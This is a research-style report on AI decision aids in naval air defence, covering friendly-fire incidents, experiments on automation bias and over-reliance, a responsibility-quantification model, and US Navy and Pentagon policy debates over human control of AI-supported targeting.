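An aid that ranked threats from the same data would probably have repeated the error. This is an inference from the inputs, which would have been unidentified tracks heading for the carrier during a missile attack, without a usable IFF reply or Link 16 report. The aid would also have been faster than the crew. The crew targeted a third jet without firing, and an aid that shortened the time from targeting to firing could have led to a third shot.

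An aid that monitored its own inputs might have warned the crew. A ship often has aircraft nearby that it knows are friendly, such as its own helicopter, and software could record whether the IFF system shows their replies. Suppose that a working system misses 2% of replies, a failing one misses half, and the aid warns the crew when at least three of the last ten replies are missing. It would detect the failing system about 95% of the time and give a false warning in fewer than one check in 1,000. With one check a minute, that is about one false warning every 19 hours.

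Real faults would be harder to detect because they come in bursts and may affect only one mode or one display. The warning would have stayed on the screen through the change of shift, when the crew lost track of the fault. But on a ship where IFF failed often, the warning would also have appeared often, and watchstanders might have learned to ignore it.

A warning about IFF alone would also have left Gettysburg's crew believing that everyone had landed, so the aid would need to count aircraft as well. The carrier's crew knows how many jets have launched and how many have come back, and a line reading "three still airborne" would have contradicted the belief on Gettysburg. Keeping this count needs a working link between the two ships but no machine learning.

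Designers would then have to decide what the aid should recommend while its inputs are in doubt. It could withdraw its advice, the kind of safe fail that Johnson and colleagues proposed. But the Houthis had fired missiles that evening, and a crew who held fire against every contact that had not replied could have let a missile through to the carrier. A better design might keep recommending shots at tracks with positive evidence against them, such as a flight path that began in Yemen, and mark the tracks that looked hostile only because they had not replied.

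Software could help less when a team does not correct its captain. It could alert him when another station in the strike group shows his target as friendly, as the lawyer's screen apparently did at 11:25. The alert would not depend on a junior sailor being willing to contradict him. But TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire that night, and a busy crew can miss a message on a screen just as easily.

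### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

Three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, from US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2026), states that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. CENTCOM said it was investigating the cause but does not appear to have published any findings. On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 went down off Oman, and its pilot was rescued. Gordon's *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (2026) cites people familiar with the initial review,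 who said another American fighter had probably hit it. Iran's military also blamed an American misidentification, according to Arab News' *Iran’s military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash*, but CENTCOM has confirmed only that it is investigating. If fighters fired the shots in both cases, their aircrew may have made the mistakes, using different displays and information from those in a ship's CIC or a Patriot battery.

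## Experiments on when people follow a wrong recommendation

Some researchers have deliberately given people wrong recommendations and counted how many they accepted. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) did this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

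### Cadets and the public

Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or an enemy by looking at the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. They had 7 or 10 seconds to decide. After five practice aircraft, with feedback, they judged ten more. In the last five rounds, some aircraft had one of the three features completely hidden. Each participant gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and then kept the answer or changed it. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing". The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, and in some rounds they gave none.

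| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer, all advisers | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still undergoing testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (easier rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice (easier rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14% for the cadets and 23% for the public, but the gap is similar. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made little difference to how often the public switched.

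Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested aid more is sensible, because testing usually improves an aid. In this experiment, though, the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, and the cadets had no way to check the claim they were trusting. An aid that had passed extensive tests against the wrong threats would gain the same extra trust.

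The last two rows of the table cover the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer. The AI's advice was wrong in about half of these rounds. In those rounds, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI.

The similar rates of rejecting right advice are harder to interpret, because the recorded rejections seem to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had nothing to change. If half of the cadets' 516 rounds came with right advice, the 229 recorded rejections would be 89% of those 258 rounds. But cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. If they did as well in these rounds, about 199 of the 258 first answers were already right. That leaves about 30 real rejections in the 59 rounds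 where the first answer was wrong, or roughly half.

The same calculation for the public, who scored 52% in practice, gives about 80%. These estimates are rough because the timed rounds were harder than practice, but they suggest that the cadets may have been better than the public at accepting right advice as well as at resisting wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues instead conclude that the two groups were equally averse.

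A practice score of 52% on a two-way choice is barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five aircraft give only a crude measure of skill. The cadets also knew more about AI, which the academy teaches, but background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for group. The cadets' advantage may therefore come from selection or general military training as much as from lessons about AI.

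The cadets were not watchstanders, and they worked alone on a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, with no fatigue and no long run of correct advice to make them complacent. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. But the study measures willingness to take an AI's advice, which could well have changed in those three years. The study also could not detect errors of omission, since participants never had to act without a prompt.

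### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from a larger survey. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between.

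The results roughly followed that curve. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% in the middle and fell to 16% for those with the most. These differences are modest, and the figure for the top of the scale is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. A switch can also correct a wrong answer. Better evidence comes from people who had done badly in practice. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the switches prompted by AI advice were to the right answer, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

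Less skilled participants were also more likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. The exception was advice from a well-trained human analyst, which changed people's answers about 24% of the time regardless of their skill. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes relied on a trusted human adviser, so a navy worried about operators deferring to software should also test how readily they defer to colleagues.

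Horowitz and Kahn did not measure the effect of teaching people about AI, so the curve does not prove that a short course would make sailors too trusting. But it is a reason to test sailors after such a course rather than assume it has helped.

### When the aid is nearly always right

The rare mistakes of a more accurate aid can be harder to catch. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with "constantly highly accurate" automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. One explanation, from Hawley's account of Patriot operators, is that people stop checking when checks never find anything. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) adds that over-reliance is often a rational trade-off, because checking takes effort.

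A more accurate aid can be much safer overall even if its operator follows a larger share of its wrong recommendations. Suppose one aid is right 99% of the time and its operator follows 60% of its wrong recommendations. Another is right 80% of the time, and its operator, who has learned to be suspicious, follows only 20% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 recommendations, the first operator follows 6 of 10 wrong ones and the second follows 40 of 200.

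That advantage shrinks if an enemy can choose when the aid fails. A decoy that fools both aids will succeed 60% of the time against the crew with the accurate aid and 20% of the time against the other crew. The Navy therefore needs to know what share of an aid's mistakes its crews catch, as well as how often the aid is right. The review compared steady accuracy with varying accuracy, and the variation itself may have kept people checking, so the review does not show that a worse aid would be safer.

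A medical experiment shows that people can come to trust a system after only a few correct recommendations. As *Augmentation or erosion* recounts, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, respectively.

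Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. Correct suggestions probably raised the higher accuracy figures somewhat, so the fall in accuracy overstates the harm compared with working unaided. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to assume that the cadets' low error rate would last through a month at sea with a good aid.

### Military tasks

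Experiments closer to combat have found both over-reliance and under-reliance. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close copy of a real AI targeting aid. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion (reluctance to rely on the aid) rather than automation bias, especially when an attack could cause high collateral damage. A review cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) also found under-reliance more common than over-reliance across many kinds of human-AI work, though with large differences between settings.

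*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports the opposite problem. In two simulations, people identified targets as enemies or civilian allies and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. Their accuracy fell by about 20% in both. According to UC Merced's *Study* (2024), about two-thirds of them changed their minds when the robot disagreed, although the researchers had told them it could be wrong. The two-thirds figure is not comparable with the cadets' 3.9%, which is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

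In both military simulations, people were more cautious about advice to do harm. The Israeli personnel were most averse when civilians were at risk, and the participants in the robot study were less willing to reverse an identification of an ally than of an enemy. This caution may be weaker in air defence, where holding fire can also seem deadly, as it did to the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado.

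People on a night watch are also likely to be more tired than people answering a survey. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested an aid that marks possible threats for people searching for them underwater. The aid did not improve detection at times of day when participants were alert. When they were tired, their performance with the aid did not decline, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A rule that lets operators act without a second opinion when they feel sure would therefore be least safe late in a watch.

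Operators' stated views on these risks are more reassuring than people's behaviour in some of these tests. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), a study with Belgian defence funding, found that people in the maritime field were generally open to AI aids but wary of over-reliance, distraction and loss of expertise. The participants in the robot study had also heard that the advice could be wrong.

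### How much an approver adds

Even an operator who behaves sensibly may have little influence on the outcome. Two engineers at Tel Aviv University, Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure that influence. For a weapon system in which the aid classifies each object and a person makes the final decision, the person's share of responsibility is

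Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

Here Y is the aid's classification, Z is whether the system engages the object, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is how uncertain an outsider would be about whether the system will fire, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty left once the outsider knows the aid's classification. The share is 0 if the operator approves everything the aid recommends, since no uncertainty is left, and 1 if the operator's decisions are unrelated to the aid's classifications.

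Suppose the aid labels half of all objects hostile. If an operator overrides one label in ten, equally often in each direction, the labels leave 47% of the uncertainty (entropy) in the operator's decisions unexplained. If the operator overrides only one in 60, that share falls to 12%.

Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. Students played factory quality inspectors, judging from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while an aid also classified each item. Douer and Meyer set how well the student and the aid could each tell good items from defective ones. They measured this ability as sensitivity, the distance between the average readings for good and defective items, in standard deviations. In one case, the student's sensitivity was 1, which corresponds to being right about 69% of the time,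 and the aid's was 2.3, or about 87%.

| | Ideal use of the aid | What students did |
|---|---|---|
| Student's share of responsibility | 12% | 46% |
| Combined sensitivity of student and aid | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Even an ideal student could have added almost nothing, because the best possible combined sensitivity was about the same as the aid's alone. The real students intervened much more than they should have, which lowered the combined sensitivity to a level that corresponds to about 84% correct. They would have done better to copy the aid every time. They knew that the aid was good but overestimated their own ability. *Human-AI Complementarity* notes that people and AI together frequently do worse than one of them alone, as happened here.

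In the Douer and Meyer model, an ideal operator's share of responsibility falls below 20% when the aid's sensitivity is more than double the person's, and almost to zero when it is triple. Requiring a person to approve each shot does not by itself give that person much control. The model gives the same share whether the operator must approve a shot or can only veto it, because it leaves out time. It therefore misses the danger of a distracted operator who does nothing.

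An approver's share rises when the aid's designers weigh mistakes differently from the operator. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, explain that designers make mine-detection aids flag too much rather than miss a mine. Douer and Meyer calculated the effect for an aid of unchanged sensitivity that caught 99.6% of defective items but also flagged 65% of good ones. The inspector's ideal share rose from 12% to 73%, because the inspector had to sort the real defects from the false alarms. On a crowded screen, that sorting could be more work than one person can do.

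The measure shows how independent the operator is of the aid, not how useful the operator is. A person who ignored the aid and tossed a coin would score 100%. It is also an average, so an operator who overrides one label in 60 scores low even if that override saves an airliner. The weapon example assumes that the person and the aid use separate evidence. On a warship, both may depend on the same faulty IFF reply, which leaves the operator with even less to add. A radio call to the pilot would give the operator information that the aid lacks.

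An aid can give its worst advice in the cases that operators find hardest to judge without it. For the ship collision-avoidance experiments in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the researchers programmed the aid to make more errors as the choice of which way to turn became harder, because they thought this likely in real life.

### Which remedies worked

Making people commit to an answer before they see the advice is one of the best-supported remedies for over-reliance. *Human-AI Complementarity* reports that it can reduce over-reliance because it forces people to analyse the problem themselves. Participants in the West Point study answered first and were even reminded of their answer, so the study's low rates of following wrong advice may not apply to an aid that labels a track before anyone has looked at it. The reminder may also have made people stick to their first answers when the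 advice was right. The remedy is not complete, since participants in the robot study also identified each target first and still followed wrong advice.

Independent checks also work well. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it for themselves. However, in one study that *Human-AI Complementarity* cites, a workflow that took people through the AI's reasoning in several steps reduced blind reliance but may have led them to reject good advice.

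Showing operators the aid's uncertainty has worked less well. According to the same paper, numerical confidence scores do not reliably improve people's judgement of when to trust an aid, and can increase over-reliance. One difficulty is that a single figure hides the conditions that affect reliability. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* tested 98 students on a submarine periscope simulator with an aid that identified ships. The aid was right half the time overall, but always in clear weather, half the time in haze and never in fog. Telling a watchstander that it was "50% reliable" would be nearly useless, whereas telling them not to use it in fog would exclude a third of the images and two-thirds of the errors. Useful communication from the aid helped people adjust their trust, but making it seem more human did not.

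Explanations reduced algorithm aversion among the Israeli personnel and led them to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully, which helps where people reject good advice. But in a study of disinformation that *Human-AI Complementarity* cites, written explanations made non-experts more accurate overall while leading them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. A tired officer could come to trust a false hostile label in the same way if a language model explained it. The TADMUS display is a more promising design because it also showed the evidence against an assessment.

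In one experiment, a warning barely reduced errors while people were using an aid, but it helped more after the aid was taken away. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes how participants classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells, with an aid that was wrong about one type. People working alone misclassified 4% of that type. With the aid, the error rate was 35% without a warning and 32% with one. After the researchers removed the aid, people who had used it without a warning still got 24% wrong, against 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never had the aid. This is relevant to loss of manual skill, because a crew may keep making a faulty aid's mistakes after switching it off.

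The evidence for training crews with an aid that sometimes fails is indirect. The finding that people make fewer automation-bias errors when an aid's accuracy varies suggests that they keep checking it after seeing it fail. But Douer and Meyer's students had 50 learning trials with each aid, with feedback after every trial, and still gave the better aid too little weight. Drills in which the aid mostly fails could teach a crew to reject good advice, so trainers would need to include enough correct recommendations to measure both how often the crew does that and how often it follows wrong advice.

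Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports researchers' advice to test people and algorithms together, with the algorithm performing well, moderately and badly. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, a genetics study, used a similar procedure in a simulated military command post. Participants chose targets for 50 trials unaided, 50 with advice that was always right, and then 200 in which one recommendation in five was wrong. The Navy could run the same sequence with watchstanders in a CIC simulator, ideally with a much longer run of correct advice and far fewer errors, since an aid that is wrong a fifth of the time would soon make any crew wary.

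## The US Navy's debate over which AI it needs

Hardly anyone in the Navy's public debate argues against using AI aids. Officers and officials disagree about who should get them first, how much proof to wait for, and what happens to a crew that can no longer manage without them. They also disagree about what "AI" means, with some using it for software that assigns missiles and others for software that summarises intelligence for an admiral or reads engine logs.

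### Destroyer, headquarters or engine room

The Navy's Integrated Combat System is the plan closest to the network of aids that Johnson proposed. Destroyers and cruisers run Aegis, while carriers and amphibious ships run the Ship Self-Defense System. The Navy wants one software suite for all of them. A Hudson Institute proposal had already linked this idea to battle management aids. Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, then the Navy's director of surface warfare, told C4ISRNET (2023) that the aim was for the combat systems of several ships to work out a shared course of action from the ships' positions, remaining munitions and other factors. An aid would show people the option most likely to succeed. The options would eventually include jamming and directed-energy weapons as well as missiles.

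One suite could reduce the clutter of separate systems that Iversen and DiVita described. Moore (2022), in *PEO IWS X Program Overview and ICS Development*, contrasts the old arrangement, in which separate offices each built custom software for their own hardware, with common software and standards. With common software, both corrections and mistakes can reach every ship quickly. The Navy had already found some Aegis faults across the fleet after the Gettysburg shootdown.

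Bryan Clark, a naval analyst at the Hudson Institute, told C4ISRNET that the Navy's planned command tools did not yet contain much AI. He said they relied on simulation to propose actions, with perhaps enough machine learning to filter out ideas that had failed or that commanders had not chosen before. He also hoped the tools would make American formations less predictable to China. The filter works against that goal, because removing options that past commanders did not choose tends to leave the moves China already expects.

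Other officers would introduce AI at headquarters first. A maritime operations center (MOC) is a fleet-level headquarters, usually ashore, that plans and directs naval operations. In *Accelerate Human-Machine Teaming in the Maritime Operations Center* (2025), Posey urged the new chief of naval operations, the Navy's most senior officer, to speed up the use of AI in MOCs. Posey, a naval flight officer who teaches at the US Army War College, thinks AI could take over burdensome work so that watchstanders can pass the fleet commander only the most important information. His conditions include common data standards and watchstanders who know the software's limits before they arrive at the MOC.

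In April 2026, Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza, who commands Naval Information Forces, said he expects people and AI in the Navy's Maritime Operations Centers to "anticipate adversary actions and recommend optimal courses of action" (Taylor, 2026, *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says*).

The Navy needs help handling its data. Vice Admiral Karl Thomas, the director of naval intelligence, said in January 2025 that the volume of sensor data was "kicking my butt in some areas". Nextgov's *Navy ops centers need AI to sift through troves of intel data* (2025) reports that he found it hardest to decide which source to trust for a target's position and then to keep that position current. A missile flying at 500 knots takes an hour to cover 500 nautical miles, and by then a ship steaming at 30 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square nautical miles. Software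 that quickly merges new sightings would shrink that circle, provided the sightings are of the right ship.

Predicting what an enemy will do is harder. A CSET report on decision aids for commanders distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which nobody has accurate models or direct observations. Software can calculate how far a ship could have travelled, but it cannot determine with certainty whether the captain means to attack, however much data the maritime operations center collects. Any recommended course of action that depends on the captain's intention is therefore uncertain too, even if the software labels it optimal.

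Headquarters began adopting AI earlier. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that by early 2026 all the US combatant commands, the joint headquarters that direct operations, had licences for the Maven Smart System, which gathers intelligence and helps staff choose targets. In 2022, an Army corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. The Army changed in many other ways over those 19 years, so AI probably does not account for the whole reduction in staff.

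Staff officers also have more time to check the software's output. Planning a day's air sorties takes 72 hours in the standard joint process, and an officer who doubts a recommendation has time to call the unit concerned, while a tactical action officer with a missile 29 seconds away does not. But a MOC's errors can affect more ships, because a wrong position sent from headquarters may reach the whole fleet.

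Babick's July 2026 article, *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, begins with the ship's machinery and paperwork. An XO, or executive officer, is a ship's second in command. Babick wants software that spots recurring faults in maintenance records, condenses logs, finds the right emergency procedure during a fire or flood, and helps with training. He is a retired naval officer who works for EdgeRunner, an AI vendor, and has experience deploying AI that runs on local computers. His advice therefore favours the kind of product he knows.

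The Gettysburg shootdown supports his priority. A tool that found the recurring IFF fault in the ship's records could have alerted the XO before the strikes began. But the tool would have needed records of the faults, and the crew had not reported them properly.

Maintenance predictions are also easy to check. If an aid predicts that a pump will fail within a month, the engineers will know by the end of the month whether it was right, whereas a destroyer's crew may complete a deployment without learning whether their aid would have recognised an attack. Maintenance is therefore a sensible place for the Navy to learn how to run and monitor such software, although a good record of predicting pump failures would not be evidence that an aid can identify aircraft.

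### How much proof to wait for

Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, argues in his February 2026 strategy, the Fighting Instructions, that treating AI "as experimental rather than foundational" has limited its value and slowed its adoption. According to FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026), he told a conference that he was "not satisfied" with the Navy's progress. The Navy was then piloting tools for maintenance forecasting, decision support, tracking activity at sea and managing "kill webs", in which many sensors and weapons can work together. It had not fully integrated AI into its training cycles, certification or readiness work.

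According to FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026), John Phelan, then Navy Secretary, told the same conference that "the complexity of the battlespace exceeds human cognition alone" and that compressed timelines demand instant decisions. In July the acting secretary, Hung Cao, announced a data and AI strategy under which the Navy will pick promising projects, evaluate them rapidly for full use, and "push risk determinations to the lowest level", according to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026).

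Maven's history partly supports Caudle. Its first test with the Army corps, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but within two years it was central to the corps' targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco credit collaboration between operators and software engineers, and they want the military to deploy new tools to command centres during real operations. But Maven was experimental in the ordinary sense, since it became useful through two years of trial and correction. The US Air Force's two-week sprints also produced promising tools, but none was ready for operational use. Calling a tool foundational would not have shortened that work. A pilot wastes time when nobody has decided which results would lead the Navy to adopt or drop the tool.

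Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner wants more assurance before a tool is used in operations. She directs warfighting integration in N2/N6, the directorate that sponsored Johnson's first study. GovCIO Media's *Inside the Navy’s Push for Trustworthy AI at the Tactical Edge* reports that reducing hallucinations is a top priority for her. She also says staff must understand how the AI reached a recommendation, so that they can check it against the mission, their planning assumptions and ethical standards.

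Her condition is difficult to reconcile with Phelan's premise. If the battlespace is too complex for people to grasp, staff cannot test a recommendation by working out the whole answer themselves, though they can still test parts of it. Suppose an aid recommends moving a destroyer 60 miles north because a submarine may be approaching the carrier. An officer can check when the last submarine report came in, who made it, how many interceptors the destroyer has left and which ship will cover the gap. If the submarine report doesn't exist, the officer has caught a hallucination without understanding the model's weights. But the officer cannot easily tell whether the aid left out a second report.

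Phelan's plans for retraining would make it harder to rely on earlier tests. The Navy is deploying a Data Edge Collection Kit, or DECK, which will let ships collect data at sea and use it to retrain AI models. Phelan said it turns ships into "learning systems, not static platforms". Retraining would clearly help if an enemy introduced a drone that was not in the models' training data. But Johnson and colleagues warned in 2021 about aids that change after testing. The crew could test each new version on the same recorded tracks before using it, and keep the old version in case the new one did worse.

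Moving decisions about risk down the chain of command would also save time. A captain knows the condition of the ship's sensors better than an office in Washington does, but may not know that a model has failed on four other ships. Captains would therefore need a fleet-wide record of failures to make these decisions quickly. CSET recommends keeping such records, as the services already do for accidents.

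### When the aid stops working

Babick argues that an aid must, at a minimum, work without a connection to shore. A destroyer can lose its satellite link because of jamming, a broken antenna or the crew's decision to stop transmitting to avoid revealing the ship's position. He therefore considers cloud-based AI a peacetime tool presented as one for war.

At least one plan for the Integrated Combat System is hard to reconcile with this. Joe DePietro of Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis software, told C4ISRNET that ships would no longer have to store the whole software library and could download what they needed on demand. This would save space and make updates easier. But a ship that had gone silent before downloading the right module would have to fight without it, unless the Navy decided in advance which modules must always be aboard.

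Running fleets from MOCs raises the same difficulty with people. Nextgov reports concern that "fighting from the MOC", a goal the Navy set in 2024, could leave commanders at sea less able to change plans in the Pacific, where they can't count on a connection. Thomas answered that if orders don't get through, the Navy's trust in those commanders is "the failsafe or the fallback". That is the Navy's traditional answer and probably the right one, but it works only if commanders keep practising making decisions on their own while they still have a connection.

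Babick calls the loss of skill "the dependency trap". If watchstanders always let software match up their tracks, they will be slow and unsure when they have to do it by hand. He cites GPS as a precedent, because within a generation it eroded the fleet's ability to navigate by the stars. The Navy is still trying to recover that skill.

Whether an aid is still worth having despite this depends on how often it is unavailable and how much skill the crew lose. Suppose a crew who have never had an aid identify 90% of tracks correctly, and a crew with one identify 97%. The table shows the second crew's average accuracy if their unaided accuracy falls to 75%, or to only 85% because they regularly drill without the aid.

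| Share of tracks handled without the aid | Unaided accuracy falls to 75% | Unaided accuracy falls to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| 30% | 90.4% | 93.4% |
| 60% | 83.8% | 89.8% |

A crew that does not drill is better off with the aid as long as it is missing for less than about 32% of tracks. Drills raise that limit to 58%. On these averages, most aids would look worthwhile. But an enemy who can jam the ship's links or damage its computers will attack when the aid is down. In that fight, a crew used to the aid scores 75%, or 85% if it has drilled, while a crew that never had one scores 90%.

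Babick therefore wants aids to be an extra layer, so that a crew that loses them can still perform as well as it did before. He tells XOs to ask what manual process exists if the system fails, whether watchstanders have trained in that process, and whether the crew still holds the ship's knowledge. This standard conflicts with one of the main attractions of AI, doing the same work with fewer people. If 20 people with Maven replace 2,000, the 20 cannot do the work by hand when Maven fails. For a given task, the Navy can have either the savings or the manual fallback, and it would do better to choose between them openly before a battle.

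One of Babick's readers, who had managed factories and data centres for 40 years, replied that AI would be most useful just after battle damage or a power failure. Hundreds of alarms can overwhelm operators in the first five minutes, and software could use colour to show which systems still work. The suggestion is attractive, but operators would be relying on the aid when its own power supply and sensors are least reliable. The display would need to show a damaged sensor that sends nothing in a different colour from a healthy one.

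Babick's last demand, that aids should fail "loudly enough that watch standers notice", addresses that kind of fault. It is harder to meet when the aid is running normally but is wrong. He accepts that models can fail silently and make confident errors. To deal with these, he relies on aids that show their reasoning and state their uncertainty, and on watchstanders who question the output. Of these three safeguards, questioning the output has the most support from the experiments on wrong recommendations.

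President Trump's June 2026 order on AI in national security requires agencies to ensure that, without government approval, no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on. A model running on the ship's own computers would help meet both this requirement and Babick's, though the crew would still depend on its supplier for repairs and updates.

### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

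The Pentagon's main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, then responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" but sets requirements. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), commanders and operators must use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The 2012 version, as FAS quotes it, also lists ways such weapons may fail, including human error, poor interaction between people and machines, degraded communications and coding errors. The Vincennes, Patriot and Gettysburg cases together involved nearly all of these.

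The directive applies to weapon systems, and an aid may or may not be part of one. Software that picks out targets inside Aegis is part of a weapon system on any ordinary reading. A planning tool in a MOC that suggests targets to a staff officer is harder to classify, even if the officer nearly always agrees with it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole software-run kill chain as a weapon system itself, which would require a new definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for a smaller update to the existing terms.

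The directive may already have changed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego asked in a letter what would protect troops if the Pentagon shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026).

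Gallego had reasons for concern besides the June order. In January the Pentagon had issued three memoranda that Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. In April it revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the doctrine's new chapter on the future, which describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a person initiates the action under current practice.

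This extends the distinction between approval and veto in Aegis and Patriot to targeting in general. In air defence, the argument for a veto rather than approval is that missiles arrive in seconds. That argument is much weaker for a joint headquarters, because most of the targets it considers are not approaching it. The doctrine describes reliance on AI alone as a serious moral and legal problem that requires clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but the chapter describes what might replace this current practice.

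Pentagon rules are stricter about code that AI writes. Under an instruction that took effect on 8 September, developers must treat such code as unverified input, and a person must review and approve any AI-made change to a function that affects safety or security. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. The Navy could apply both rules to battle management aids. A "hostile" label from a learned model would count as unverified until a watchstander or a second sensor confirmed it, and the ship would record which version of the model produced it. This check would have to be much faster than a code review, and the fastest missiles would leave no time for it.

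In late September the Pentagon also began planning a separate command for autonomous warfare, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The plan concerns unmanned systems rather than advice to crews.

### What the fleet has, and what it has asked for

In speeches, leaders tend not to distinguish between tools that sailors use, tools on trial and tools that are only planned. The table gives the most recent public status of each, though some entries are old.

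| Tool | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Licences at every combatant command | Early 2026 |
| AI that finds patterns in naval radar data | In service, according to Lockheed Martin | Undated |
| Maintenance forecasting, decision support and kill-web tools | On trial | February 2026 |
| DECK, for retraining models at sea | Navy says it is deploying it | February 2026 |
| AI recommending courses of action in MOCs | Planned | April 2026 |
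| Pentagon network of AI agents for battle management | Announced | June 2026 |
| Decision aids in the Integrated Combat System | Concept, with a lead contractor chosen later that year | 2023 |

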